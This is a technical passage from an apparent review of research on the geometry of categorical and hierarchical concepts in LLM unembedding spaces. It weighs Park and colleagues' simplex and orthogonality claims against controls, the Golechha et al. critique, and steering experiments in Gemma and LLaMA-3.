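The shuffled result shows that the estimator alone does not produce the high scores. A vector fitted to 35 unrelated words in 2,048 dimensions does not generalize to a 36th. Since the vectors fitted to real synsets do generalize to new words, the words of a synset must have something in common in Gemma's unembedding space.

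A held-out word's expected score depends on the number of training words as well as on how much the words have in common. If we treat the estimate as a plain average and suppose that all word vectors are equally long, the expected score is about nc / (1 + (n − 1)c), where n is the number of training words and c is the average cosine similarity between two different words in the set.

| Average similarity between two words | 35 training words | 350 training words |
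|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.1 are 84 degrees apart, so a set of words can be nearly perpendicular to one another and still pass the test, because averaging cancels what is specific to each word and keeps the little they share. A score near 1 shows that the words have a common component and that the training words are enough to estimate it, but the words may not cluster tightly around the corner.

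The average also cannot establish the theory's stronger claim that *every* member has the same inner product, which is how Park and colleagues put it in their 2025 conference talk in Singapore. Testing that claim requires looking at the spread around the average, which the paper plots as a standard deviation for each synset. Their appendix appropriately says that vector representations exist for "most" of the features in the verb hierarchy and in LLaMA-3.

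The inflected forms make the test easier than it looks. If the split treats "dog" and "dogs" as separate words, as Park and colleagues' description suggests, then the training set will nearly always contain another form of a held-out noun. When all four forms of the noun are present, the chance of this is about 97%. Suppose a set contains 13 unrelated nouns, each in four forms, and two forms of the same noun have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The average similarity over all pairs is only 0.03, but the formula above still gives the held-out words a score of about 0.52.

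So a synset could get halfway to the predicted score through spelling and grammar alone. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, since shuffling separates "dog" from "dogs" just as it separates "dog" from "cat". Under these assumed numbers, though, inflection alone can't produce scores close to 1. Splitting the data by noun, with all forms of a noun on the same side, would keep inflection from raising the score.

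### Similarity between concepts

The second measurement tests the prediction that close relatives in WordNet, such as siblings, have similar vectors. Park and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of noun synsets and plotted the results as a heatmap. Beside it they plotted a heatmap of 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps, up or down, between the two synsets in WordNet. A parent and child are one step apart and get 0.5. Two siblings, such as mammal and bird, are two steps apart and get 0.33.

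The two heatmaps have matching blocks and stripes. Park and colleagues present this match visually, so its strength is hard to quantify. Part of the pattern remains in a third panel, which shows the similarities after shuffling.

The surviving pairs are those in which one concept contains the other. Their vectors are similar because they share words, even when the words are arbitrary. If a parent's vector is the average of N random word vectors and its child's is the average of n of the same vectors, their expected cosine similarity is √(n/N). A child with 50 of its parent's 200 words gets a similarity of 0.5 from this overlap alone, and a child with half the words gets 0.71.

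The calculation is different for siblings, because mammals and birds have no words in common. After shuffling, their vectors are averages of unrelated random vectors, and in 2,048 dimensions their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.02 of zero. As this predicts, sibling pairs fade out in the shuffled heatmap, but they are clearly visible with the real vectors. The heatmaps' evidence about meaning therefore comes from the pairs that share no words, since the similarity between parents and children reflects shared words as well as meaning.

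*Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier poster of the same work, did not separate the two. It compared the similarities with an adjacency matrix that marks which concepts contain which, a relation that overlap produces on its own. The version published in 2025 replaced the matrix with distances in WordNet, which also reflect sibling relations, and added the shuffled panel.

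Nava and Wyart avoid the overlap in a different way. They represent each node of the hierarchy by the vector of its own word, so "bird" is the vector for the token "bird", with no contribution from "robin" or "eagle". Two nodes can then be similar only if Gemma's vectors for their words are similar. They computed all the inner products between the words of a small hierarchy of organisms and looked for the main axes of variation. In Gemma-2B, all the words have nearly the same value on the first axis. The second axis separates animals from plants, and the third and fourth separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The broad divisions of the hierarchy therefore appear on earlier axes than the fine ones, and the measurement uses neither word sets nor the discriminant estimator. This supports the heatmaps where they are weakest, though it tests the general layout of the hierarchy and not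 the vectors that Theorem 4 defines.

### Verbs and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 364 verb synsets in Gemma. Held-out verbs score as the theory predicts for most synsets, and the similarity heatmap again follows the distances in WordNet. Verbs are a weaker test of hierarchical structure because WordNet arranges them in shallower trees. The plots that pair each synset with its parent include only a little over 200 of the verb synsets, compared with about 600 noun synsets, which is nearly all of them.

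The paper also repeats the noun analysis, but not the verb analysis, on LLaMA-3-8B. The results are similar to Gemma's. For most synsets the vectors carry over to held-out words, similarities between vectors follow WordNet, and parent vectors are at right angles to child-parent differences, a result that needs its own controls. The paper doesn't state how many noun synsets passed the 50-word threshold, but the plot axes run a little past 400, compared with 593 synsets for Gemma. The drop is probably due to LLaMA-3's smaller vocabulary. It has about 128,000 tokens, half as many as Gemma-2B, so fewer words are single tokens and fewer synsets reach 50 words.

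LLaMA-3-8B is also a useful second case because it has separate matrices for reading tokens in and scoring them on the way out, whereas Gemma uses one matrix for both. A pattern found only in Gemma might come from the matrix's role in reading tokens in, which is not part of the argument about the softmax. Finding the pattern in LLaMA-3's output matrix makes that explanation less likely.

### Where the triangle and the tetrahedron come from

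The best-known pictures from the paper, a triangle of mammals, birds and fish and a tetrahedron that adds reptiles, use word lists from ChatGPT-4 rather than WordNet. Few readers would think of dividing animals as WordNet does, with synsets such as "chordate" and "invertebrate" directly below "animal", alongside others that cut across the familiar classes. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of animal and plant words, checked them by hand, and divided the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critical post, reproduces the beginning of the lists, with "beaver", "panther", "lion", "llama" and "colobus" for mammals, and "wigeon" and "parrot" for birds. As with WordNet, Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms.

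The triangle plot shows all 256,000 tokens projected onto the three-dimensional space spanned by the estimated vectors for mammal, bird and fish. Words on the lists are coloured, all other tokens are grey, and an arrow marks the animal vector. The tetrahedron plot uses the space spanned by the differences between the mammal vector and the vectors for bird, fish and reptile.

If the vectors are affinely independent, the choice of space guarantees the shape. The plots could have failed only if the coloured words had not gathered near their corners. But the corners were estimated from those same words, and we have seen that high scores on training words mean little. The plots are best read as illustrations of the definitions, with real words at the corners.

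The claim that natural concepts form simplices is supposed to rest on a theorem, not the plots. Park and colleagues prove that if a model can assign any probabilities to a concept's k values, with some context vector producing each possible division of the probability, then the vectors of those values form a simplex with k corners. If one of these vectors were a mixture of the others, its value's probability would be tied to theirs, and the model could not produce some divisions.

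Theorem 4 leads to the same result without that assumption. Suppose that the fish corner were a combination of the other three:

v_fish = r·v_mammal + s·v_bird + t·v_reptile, for some numbers r, s and t.

Taking the inner product of both sides with the vector for "trout" gives b_fish² on the left, which is positive, and 0 on the right, because a trout isn't a mammal, a bird or a reptile. The equation therefore can't hold, and the same argument applies to each of the other corners.

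The argument requires only that the four values have no words in common, not that they are kinds of animal. It therefore applies to {sandwich, running, France} as well as to {mammal, bird, fish}, so forming a simplex is not evidence that a concept is natural. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar objection on empirical grounds, reporting that such polytopes occur "practically everywhere".

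The evidence from 957 synsets concerns individual vectors and the relations between pairs of them, not whole polytopes. A large-scale test of the polytopes would have to check, for each parent in WordNet, that held-out words from the same child project to a single point in the concept's subspace and that words outside the concept project to zero. A high score on one vector or a positive similarity between two siblings does not establish either condition.

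### What the word lists leave out

The analysis includes only words that are a single token, which excludes "polar bear", "golden retriever" and rare names that the tokenizer splits into pieces. The remaining words are common ones, whose vectors training may have shaped most thoroughly. The theory doesn't cover the excluded words, because the softmax assigns probabilities to single tokens and "polar bear" has no vector of its own.

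Common words also tend to have several meanings. Like "bass", the words "seal" and "bat" each have one unembedding vector for two senses. In the WordNet analysis, such words add scatter to the scores and make the estimates less exact. Nava and Wyart kept only nouns that have one sense among their candidates and a matching token in Gemma. They also had to choose a single parent for each word, because 1,421 of WordNet's noun synsets have more than one.

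The word sets also omit non-English words, because WordNet is English but Gemma's vocabulary contains tokens from many languages. If the French "chien" is a single token, it counts as a non-animal. Such words are too few to affect a score averaged over random tokens, but under an exact version of Theorem 4, "chien" would have to lie on the same sheet as "chair".

The measurements, like the theory, cover only the final layer. Park and colleagues say that whitening the unembedding vectors does not work for inner layers.

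The models date from 2024, and the later studies of WordNet geometry described here use the same or similar ones. Nava and Wyart used Gemma-2B again in May 2026. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, from March 2026, covers LLaMA-3 models of several sizes as well as Gemma. These studies change the method more than the models. One replaces word sets with single words, and the other replaces the projection test with a judgement about which concept contains which. Running the original test on a newer model would take little computing because it needs no text or training. It does need the unembedding matrix, so it only works on models whose developers release the weights.

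## Controls: random categories and random vectors

The triangle formed by mammals, birds and fish is evidence about meaning only if categories whose words share no meaning form different shapes. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots tested such categories and found the same shapes. They raised the objection in forum posts in 2024 and presented it in 2025, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, at the conference where Park and colleagues gave their talk. In their abstract, they call the polytope and orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They are right about the shapes, but they did not test whether held-out words fall at the correct corner. The evidence on that question favours Park and colleagues.

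### Nonsense lists, emotions and an untrained matrix

Golechha and colleagues kept the original code and settings and changed only the inputs. They began with five categories from ChatGPT, each containing roughly 100 unrelated objects, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". They estimated a vector for each category and projected the vocabulary as Park and colleagues had done for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed a simplex. They then redrew the two-dimensional plot in which Park and colleagues set "mammal" against "animal", replacing "mammal" with one nonsense category and "animal" with the whole collection, and found the same right angles.

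Golechha and colleagues then tested emotions. They used ChatGPT to generate words for joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, such as "bliss" for joy and "anguish" for sadness. When they plotted the words against a vector for sadness and a vector for emotions in general, the joy words scattered around zero on the sadness axis. They argue that joy words should have negative values there, because joy is the opposite of sadness. In their view, a transformation that makes opposites look unrelated is a poor tool for studying models, and it rules out steering in both directions along one axis.

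Finally, they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one and kept the animal word lists. The right angles and the polytopes appeared again. A random matrix contains no information about which words name animals, so they concluded that this geometry does not emerge during training.

### Words that place a corner sit near it

A commenter under the post asked why anyone would expect these plots to look different. The mammal words help determine both the mammal vector and the animal vector, so they are bound to land in the quadrant that is high on both axes. The question also applies to the critics' own plot, because the words of one nonsense category help determine both of its axes.

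One can calculate the size of this effect in a model with no structure. Suppose every token has a random vector with 2,048 entries, and take the average of 100 of these vectors as the category's vector. Each of the 100 vectors contributes a hundredth of the average and is nearly perpendicular to the other 99. On the scale from the last section, where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other tokens, the 100 words score 1 on average and the rest of the vocabulary scores 0 on average, both with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The two averages are therefore more than four standard deviations apart, only because the 100 words went into the category's vector. A word from the same list that was left out of the average would score about 0.

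Shorter lists look even tidier. With 25 words the standard deviation falls to 0.11, and with 400 it rises to 0.44.

Random categories form smaller simplices than animal categories do. After whitening, the average squared length of a token vector is 2,048, because the variance is 1 in each of the 2,048 directions. An average of 100 unrelated vectors of that length has length √(2,048/100), or about 4.5. If the words have an average cosine similarity of 0.1 with one another, the length is about 15, so the corners of their simplex are more than three times as far from the origin. One reader of the critics' work, who suspected that ChatGPT's lists weren't random enough, drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead and found a similar difference. The random sets still formed simplices, but they lay closer to the centre than the animal classes did.

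### Opposites in the theory

The emotion plot is consistent with the theory. Under Theorem 4, every word that lacks an attribute has an inner product of 0 with that attribute's vector, so "bliss" should score 0 on sadness, just as "chair" does. The framework represents the opposition between joy and sadness as the difference v_joy − v_sadness. Steering both ways is still possible, because adding this difference raises the logits of joy words and lowers those of sadness words, and subtracting it does the reverse.

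A co-author of the original paper replied in the forum discussion that the critics' plot did not include an estimated joy vector. The co-author estimated the joy and sadness vectors from the critics' word lists and found a cosine similarity of 0.22 between them. This is far higher than for random directions, as expected for sibling concepts. Park and colleagues also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, because some texts make words of both kinds more likely.

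The emotion lists are also a problematic test of simplices because "disdain" and "displeasure" appear under both anger and disgust, whereas the simplex theorem assumes that no word has more than one value of the concept.

### What whitening forces

Golechha and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons why the results should appear for any categories. The first concerns whitening and depends on whether the model has more tokens than dimensions.

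If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make every token's vector perpendicular to every other. Critics give the example of a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in six dimensions. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", then divide the bleggs into three invented kinds with one letter each. Hierarchical orthogonality holds for this hierarchy, and it would hold for any other hierarchy, whatever the model had learned.

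The critics' example needs a small correction, though their conclusion still holds. They write the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c. If each letter's vector has length 1, this sum has an inner product of 1 with a and 3 with itself, so it is not perpendicular to the difference between the vector for a and the blegg vector. Under the paper's definition, however, the blegg vector is the average, (a + b + c)/3. Its inner products with a and with itself are both 1/3, so it is perpendicular to the corresponding difference.

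Gemma-2B, by contrast, has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, or 125 tokens per dimension, and at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space. The critics accept that hierarchical orthogonality is not automatic for Gemma, but argue that it should still hold approximately, because the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma. In their view, the measured cosines would be evidence of something learned only if they were clearly smaller than that.

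For the vocabulary as a whole, the whitening argument is even stronger than originally presented. Whitening fixes the average squared inner product over all pairs of tokens. If the token vectors are about equally long, the average squared cosine is about 1/2,048, the value for random vectors, whatever the model has learned. But a set of 500 mammal words contributes only about 125,000 of the roughly 33 billion pairs in this average, and all of them could have a cosine of 0.2 without visibly changing it. Whitening therefore makes two tokens picked at random nearly perpendicular, but the words of a category can still share a direction.

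The critics also point out that the definition of a causal inner product requires causally separable concepts to be perpendicular but places no condition on other concepts. An inner product that made nearly everything perpendicular would come close to satisfying this definition, so finding many right angles does not show that the inner product is the right one.

Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemma's unembedding vectors centred but not whitened, and found that the differences between child and parent vectors were no longer perpendicular to the parent vectors. They take this as support for the causal inner product, but it fits the critics' account equally well, since both sides agree that the right angles depend on whitening.

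### Escaping a convex hull

The critics' other argument is that random vectors would form polytopes too. The convex hull of k points has at most k − 1 dimensions, so if k is less than 2,048 the hull has no volume in Gemma's space. Ignoring rounding error, another random vector then has zero probability of falling inside it, so every category is a corner of the polytope. Golechha and colleagues add that this would remain true with more categories than dimensions. They cite a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, which implies that a new random vector is unlikely to land inside the hull unless there are already astronomically many others.

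Having every point as a corner is a weaker condition than being a simplex. The same reasoning applies to simplices, because the flat space through a few points also has no volume.

Four random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form a tetrahedron. In a trained model, four vectors can lie nearly in a plane, as those for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" should. Finding a tetrahedron is therefore informative only when a flat shape was a serious possibility, which it was not for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles.

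### Three claims in one picture

The simplex plots run together three claims, and random data satisfies only two of them.

| Claim | Do random vectors satisfy it? | Did the critics test it? | Did Park and colleagues test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corners are affinely independent | almost always | yes, and nonsense categories pass | no, they derived it from assumptions |
| The words used for fitting gather at their corners | largely, for short lists | yes, and nonsense categories pass | yes, in the animal plots |
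| Held-out words gather there too | no | no | only for one vector at a time, with a shuffled control |

The critics' three experiments concern the first two rows. Their post reports no test on held-out words. Such a test would have to fail with their random matrix, because a new word's random vector is unrelated to the vectors of the other words on its list.

The shuffled control from the last section is effectively the missing experiment, because it turns each synset into an arbitrary set of tokens, much like a nonsense category. Held-out words passed the test only with the real vectors, which contradicts the critics' broad claim that nothing in the findings is specific to trained models.

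The control's arbitrary tokens from Gemma's vocabulary include word fragments, punctuation and words in many languages, whereas the critics' nonsense lists consist of common English nouns for concrete things, which probably share a direction in a trained model. If the average cosine similarity of such nouns were only 0.02, then by the formula in the last section a held-out word would score about 0.67 on a vector fitted to 100 of them, and the nonsense lists would come close to passing the held-out test. But "sandwich", from one list, would score just as highly on the vector for the "toaster" list as a held-out word from that list would. A high score compared with random tokens therefore doesn't show that a category is natural. Showing that requires comparing its words with words from sibling categories.

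### Overlapping word lists produce right angles

To test hierarchical orthogonality, Park and colleagues computed, for each synset, the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The theory predicts 0, and the measured values are close to 0. Park and colleagues added controls to find out whether values near 0 could arise for other reasons.

In one control, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen feature, and the cosine moved far from 0. They conclude that the right angles are more than a by-product of high dimension, but high dimension predicts this outcome. If the child's vector and the random feature's vector are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the random feature from the child leaves a vector whose cosine with the random feature is −0.71. The control does show that two unrelated vectors fail the test, which refutes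 the simplest version of the critics' argument. But the vectors in the critics' made-up hierarchies are related, since each made-up category is part of a larger one.

In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors, and the cosine stayed close to 0. Shuffling removes the meaning of the words but keeps the overlap between the lists, because every word in the child's set is still in the parent's set. They explain in an appendix why this overlap is enough to keep the cosine near 0. Their example uses a meaningless child, {dog, sandwich, running}, and a parent that adds France, scientist and diamond. Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

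| | Weight on each of the child's three words | Weight on each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| parent | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| child | 1/3 | 0 |
| child minus parent | 1/6 | −1/6 |

The inner product of the first and last rows is 3·(1/36) − 3·(1/36) = 0. The terms cancel in the same way for any number of words, because the subset's weights and the parent's weights each add up to 1 and the parent weights all its words equally. An arbitrary subset of an arbitrary set of words therefore passes the test.

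The overlap between parent and child words also helps when the word vectors aren't perpendicular. If the child concepts divide the parent's words among them, the parent's average is the mean of the children's averages, weighted by the number of words in each child, whatever the vectors are. The parent's inner products with the child-parent differences, weighted the same way, therefore sum to zero. For example, suppose mammals and birds each made up half of "animal". Their scores on the animal vector would have to average 1, so if mammals scored 1.2, birds would score 0.8. The theory makes the stronger prediction that every child scores 1.

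### Drawing the words independently

To break the overlap, Park and colleagues estimated each synset's vector from an independently drawn 70% of its words, so a word could be in the child's sample but missing from the parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones, roughly nine times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions. Park and colleagues regard this as evidence that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

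The value −0.2 follows from the sampling. Suppose the word vectors are perpendicular with length 1 and the parent has N words. The parent's average covers only 0.7N sampled words, so its squared length rises from 1/N to 1/(0.7N). Its inner product with the child's average is still about 1/N on average, because the parent's sample includes only 70% of the child's sampled words. The inner product is therefore smaller than the parent's squared length, which makes the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference negative. The cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words, −0.19 if it has a third and −0.10 if it has a tenth.

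This effect is much weaker for real words if their vectors are similar enough. Suppose a parent has 200 words with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.1, and the child has 100 of them. The same calculation then gives −0.06 instead of −0.24, because the shared component makes up most of the parent's vector and doesn't depend on which words the sample contains. If mammal words also share a component of their own, the cosine moves even closer to 0.

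The 70% control therefore rules out overlap as the whole explanation for the real vectors. But it mainly shows that the words of a synset share a component, which the held-out test had already established. It is weaker evidence that levels of the hierarchy are at right angles. To test that, it would help to compare how much the cosines vary across children with how much they vary across arbitrary subsets of the same parent's words.

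Park and colleagues ran the same controls on the child-minus-parent and parent-minus-grandparent differences, which should also be perpendicular to each other under the theory. As before, the cosine similarities for the real vectors were near 0 in both versions, while those for the shuffled vectors were near 0 only when the lists overlapped fully. The paper also reports similar results for verbs in Gemma and for nouns in LLaMA-3.

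Nava and Wyart use single-word vectors, which avoid the overlap. They call the hierarchical geometry "real and robust", but their test doesn't measure the angles that Park and colleagues predict.

### Who answered whom

The critics' first post led to changes in the paper. One of the original authors agreed in the comments that the early experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and pointed to a second version of the preprint. That version included comparisons with random parents and shuffled vectors, as well as the 70% resampling. The version published in 2025 has all three. It does not cite the critics' posts, and its controls use WordNet synsets, not the emotion or nonsense lists.

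The critics did not address the new controls in their longer post. They had probably seen a revised version of the paper by then, because they call the orthogonality result Theorem 8, as the published paper does. The workshop poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), had used that number for the simplex theorem. In a comment, the critics said that Park and colleagues had emailed them much better shuffling controls, but that they still had concerns about steering. On their conference poster, the critics still claimed that random data gives similar results and did not mention the resampling. In their own conference talk, Park and colleagues showed the shuffled similarities next to the real ones.

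### What a convincing test would measure

Testing the polytope claim requires measuring where held-out words fall relative to several corners at once. The test would estimate the corners for mammals, birds and fish from part of each word list, keeping all forms of a noun on the same side of the split, and then project the held-out words onto the plane through the three corners. A held-out mammal should land near the mammal corner and away from the other two. The test should also include words outside the concept, such as "chair", which should all land at a single point according to the theory.

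The comparison should use the same animal words, regrouped at random into three lists. This keeps what all animal words share, including being common English nouns, and removes only the division into classes. Neither the shuffled control nor the nonsense lists does this. To see what difference the regrouped lists would make, suppose that each class has 100 training words, that two words of the same class have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and that two animal words of different classes have 0.1. On the line through the bird and mammal corners, the bird corner is at position 0 and the mammal corner is at position 1.

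| | Real classes | Same words regrouped at random |
|---|---|---|
| average position of the words that fixed the corner at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| average position of held-out words from the same list | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| distance between the corners, relative to a word vector's length | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Both columns would produce a triangle with its training words at the corners, so the pictures would look alike. The held-out words would distinguish the two, because under a random regrouping they land halfway between the corners on average. The side length is a second test that could fail, and it would also show how far apart two classes are, which the word "simplex" does not specify.

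WordNet has enough categories with several large subcategories to repeat this for hundreds of concepts. One could report the share of held-out words that land nearest their own corner, against a chance level of one in k for k values of equal size. The concepts should include some that ought not to form a simplex. For example, words grouped by both sex and language should give four corners that lie close to a plane. If the procedure found an equally good tetrahedron there, a tetrahedron for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles would carry little information.

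## Intervention: does the model use the shape?

Even a triangle that survived every control would only describe how the word vectors are arranged. Showing that a model uses the triangle requires changing something inside the model and checking that its predictions shift as the shape implies. Park and colleagues ran one such test at the last layer, but its outcome follows from the word vectors alone. Later studies intervene deeper in the network, but no known study from 2025 or 2026 steers an inner layer from one unordered value to another, such as from mammal to bird, and checks that a third value, such as fish, is unaffected.

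### The steering test

Park and colleagues took a parent contrast such as plant⇒animal, whose direction is v_animal − v_plant, scaled this vector to length 1 and added it to the context vector. They then measured the change in the difference between two words' logits, for every pair of a plant word and an animal word and every pair of a mammal word and a reptile word. The theory predicts that the odds of animal words relative to plant words rise, while the odds between mammal and reptile words stay the same. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change over all pairs.

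| Contrast added | Change for its own pairs | Child contrast | Change for child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of animal against plant by about 170, and a change of 14.42 multiplies the odds of contestant against scientist by about 1.8 million. These sizes depend on giving the vector length 1, since half the vector would give half the change. The important result is that, on average, the child pairs hardly change compared with the parent pairs.

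These numbers don't depend on the context. As in the three-token example, adding a vector v changes the difference between two logits by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) whatever the text, which Park and colleagues also point out. One could compute the whole table from the output matrix and the word lists without running the model.

The test therefore checks the estimated vectors against the vocabulary, as the measurements in the earlier sections did, and does not observe computation inside the network. The model does use the arrangement in a trivial sense, because every prediction passes through the output matrix. It is still unknown whether the earlier layers work with the categories, for example by moving the context vector from the mammal corner towards the bird corner when a text mentions feathers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the 2024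 work covers only static representations in the output matrix.

### What the averages hide

Definition 3 requires the odds between every mammal and every reptile to stay the same, which is a stricter condition than the table's averages test. The spread for mammal⇒reptile is 1.22, so for a pair one standard deviation from the mean, the odds change by a factor of about three. The comparison is fairer if the added vector is scaled down until the parent odds change tenfold. One standard deviation among the child pairs is then a factor of 1.7 for mammal⇒reptile, 1.4 for crystal⇒food and 1.2 for athlete⇒player, where the theory predicts exactly 1. Steering towards "animal" therefore raises the odds of some mammals over some reptiles and lowers the odds for other pairs, and these effects cancel in the average.

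Whitening gives a baseline for these spreads. Along any direction of length 1, the whitened vocabulary has a variance of 1, so the change for two random tokens has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The child pairs have spreads of 1.22, 1.54 and 1.14. Adding plant⇒animal therefore changes the odds between a mammal and a reptile almost as much as it changes the odds between two random tokens.

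The large changes in the parent rows also need a baseline, because the words in the table include those that Park and colleagues used to estimate the vectors. If each parent concept were a list of n unrelated tokens with vectors of about equal length, and the concept's vector were the average of its list, the mean change for parent pairs would be the distance between the two averages, √(4,096/n). That is 9.1 for lists of 50 words, 6.4 for 100 and 4.5 for 200. Child pairs would still average about 0, for the same reason that overlapping word lists produce right angles. Shuffled vectors would therefore produce the same pattern of a large change for the parent and none for the child.

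By this estimate, the change of 14.42 for scientist⇒contestant is well beyond chance, since even the shortest lists that Park and colleagues allowed would give only about 9. The 5.13 for plant⇒animal is harder to judge, because two random lists of 150 words would give 5.2. WordNet's lists of animals and plants are probably longer than that, which would put 5.13 above chance, but the table has no shuffled column to check this. It also doesn't separate held-out words from the rest.

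Even with these repairs, the table would test only the theory's prediction about a parent and its children, whereas the shape of {mammal, bird, fish} concerns three siblings. In the worked example with three-entry vectors, adding v_bird − v_mammal changed the logits of mammals, birds and fish by −9, +9 and 0. The corresponding experiment in Gemma would record all three changes, and the change for fish is the one that could contradict the theory. Sibling vectors in Gemma have positive similarity, which already gives some reason to doubt that this change would be zero.

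### Logits, probabilities and points inside the triangle

Even when the odds between two words stay constant, their probabilities can change, because those also depend on every other token. Three of the original authors, with Todd Nief, raised this problem with their earlier tests in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). They measured how adding a concept vector to the context vector of Gemma-3-4B changes the whole output distribution. One prompt ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to shift probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Partway through the shift, plain addition gave a good deal of probability to "to", an unrelated word.

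Their remedy, which they call dual steering, uses a second description of the context, the average of all unembedding vectors weighted by the next-token probabilities. It adds the concept vector to this average and then finds the context vector that produces the result. They prove that among all context vectors at which a linear probe for the concept reaches a chosen value, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution diverges least from the original. The proof assumes an accurate probe, and the experiments cover binary concepts such as English⇒French. In these experiments, both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering changed the other probabilities less.

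The meaning of a point inside a polytope depends on which of the two descriptions is used. In the worked example, mammal words are at (3, 0, 0), bird words at (0, 3, 0) and fish words at (0, 0, 3). If the model gives mammals 50% of the probability and birds and fish 25% each, the weighted average is (1.5, 0.75, 0.75). This point is inside the triangle, and the three probabilities can be recovered exactly from its position. If the model also gives some probability to other words, the average moves off the triangle towards the origin.

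Context vectors behave differently. Suppose one context gives 90% to a mammal word, 1% to a bird word and 9% to everything else, and another swaps the mammal and bird figures. Halfway along the straight line between the two context vectors, each word's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two end values. The mammal and bird words then get 34% each, and everything else gets 32%. An even mixture of the two predictions would give 45.5%, 45.5% and 9%. Park and colleagues found the same effect between a context where "Paris" fit and one where "Berlin" fit. At the midpoint, the likely words were ones that suited both contexts, such as "the" and "called".

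A test of steering between two corners, such as mammal and bird, has to compare words for a third value, such as fish, with unrelated words. Fish words can become more probable halfway from mammal to bird merely because all words outside the two classes do. If the odds of "trout" against "chair" stay the same, steering has left fish unchanged in the sense that the theory requires.

### What would count as causal use

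A convincing case would combine several interventions, each with an outcome that the polytope forbids.

| Intervention | The polytope predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Move from the mammal corner to the bird corner | Birds gain on mammals, and the odds of fish against unrelated words stay the same | Fish gain or lose as well |
| Move to a point inside the triangle | The balance among the three classes follows the position of the point | The output jumps to one class or to unrelated words |
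| Move the same distance in a direction that leaves the shape | The balance among the classes changes much less | The effect is as large as for a move along the shape |
| Make the same moves at an earlier layer | The later layers carry them through to the text | The moves have no effect, or it varies unpredictably with the context |

When an intervention changes the vector at an earlier layer, such as layer 10, the remaining layers process the changed vector, so the effect can't be calculated from the output matrix alone. If moving the vector from mammal to bird made the model write about birds and changed nothing else, the shape would be part of the model's computation.

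Even a successful intervention might not show that the model itself computes with the shape. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a handle that controls behaviour from a variable that the model itself computes with. A vector that reliably makes a model polite is a handle. To claim that the model has a politeness variable, one would also want the vector to work on other kinds of text and combine predictably with the rest of the computation.

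Steering also doesn't show how many dimensions a concept occupies, although the simplex account predicts a specific number. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests how many dimensions a binary concept, whether an answer is correct, occupies in the activation (the vector the network holds at some layer). It uses distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace such that swapping that part of the activation between a correct and an incorrect example flips the model's prediction. Across five models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2-7B, the best subspaces had between one and five dimensions, and 32-dimensional subspaces did worse in four of the five models.

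The same search would suit a categorical concept. Exchanging any value for any other should take at least two dimensions for {mammal, bird, fish} and at least five for the six animal classes in Park and colleagues' lists. If two dimensions were enough for all six, the classes would lie in a plane at that layer and so would not form a simplex there.

### Steering between three corners

The closest known experiment used simplices that an algorithm found without starting from a list of categories. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a fixed list of 16,384. Levinson grouped directions that lie in a common low-dimensional subspace and fitted a simplex to each group. Thirteen groups fitted well, eleven with three corners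 and two with four. For comparison, Levinson also grouped the directions at random, and three of those groups passed the same screening.

A language model then wrote a description of the texts near each corner. Levinson steered the model under study by pushing its activation towards a chosen corner at one of three strengths, and did so at a single position, over a short stretch or throughout the text. The steered model wrote a continuation, and a second language model judged whether it matched the corner's description. Eight of the thirteen groups had corners distinct enough to judge this way.

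The eight real groups had steering scores from 0.118 to 0.419, where 1 would mean that every continuation matched. The random groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, so only one real group scored higher than the best random one. Levinson therefore doesn't count the other seven scores as confirmation.

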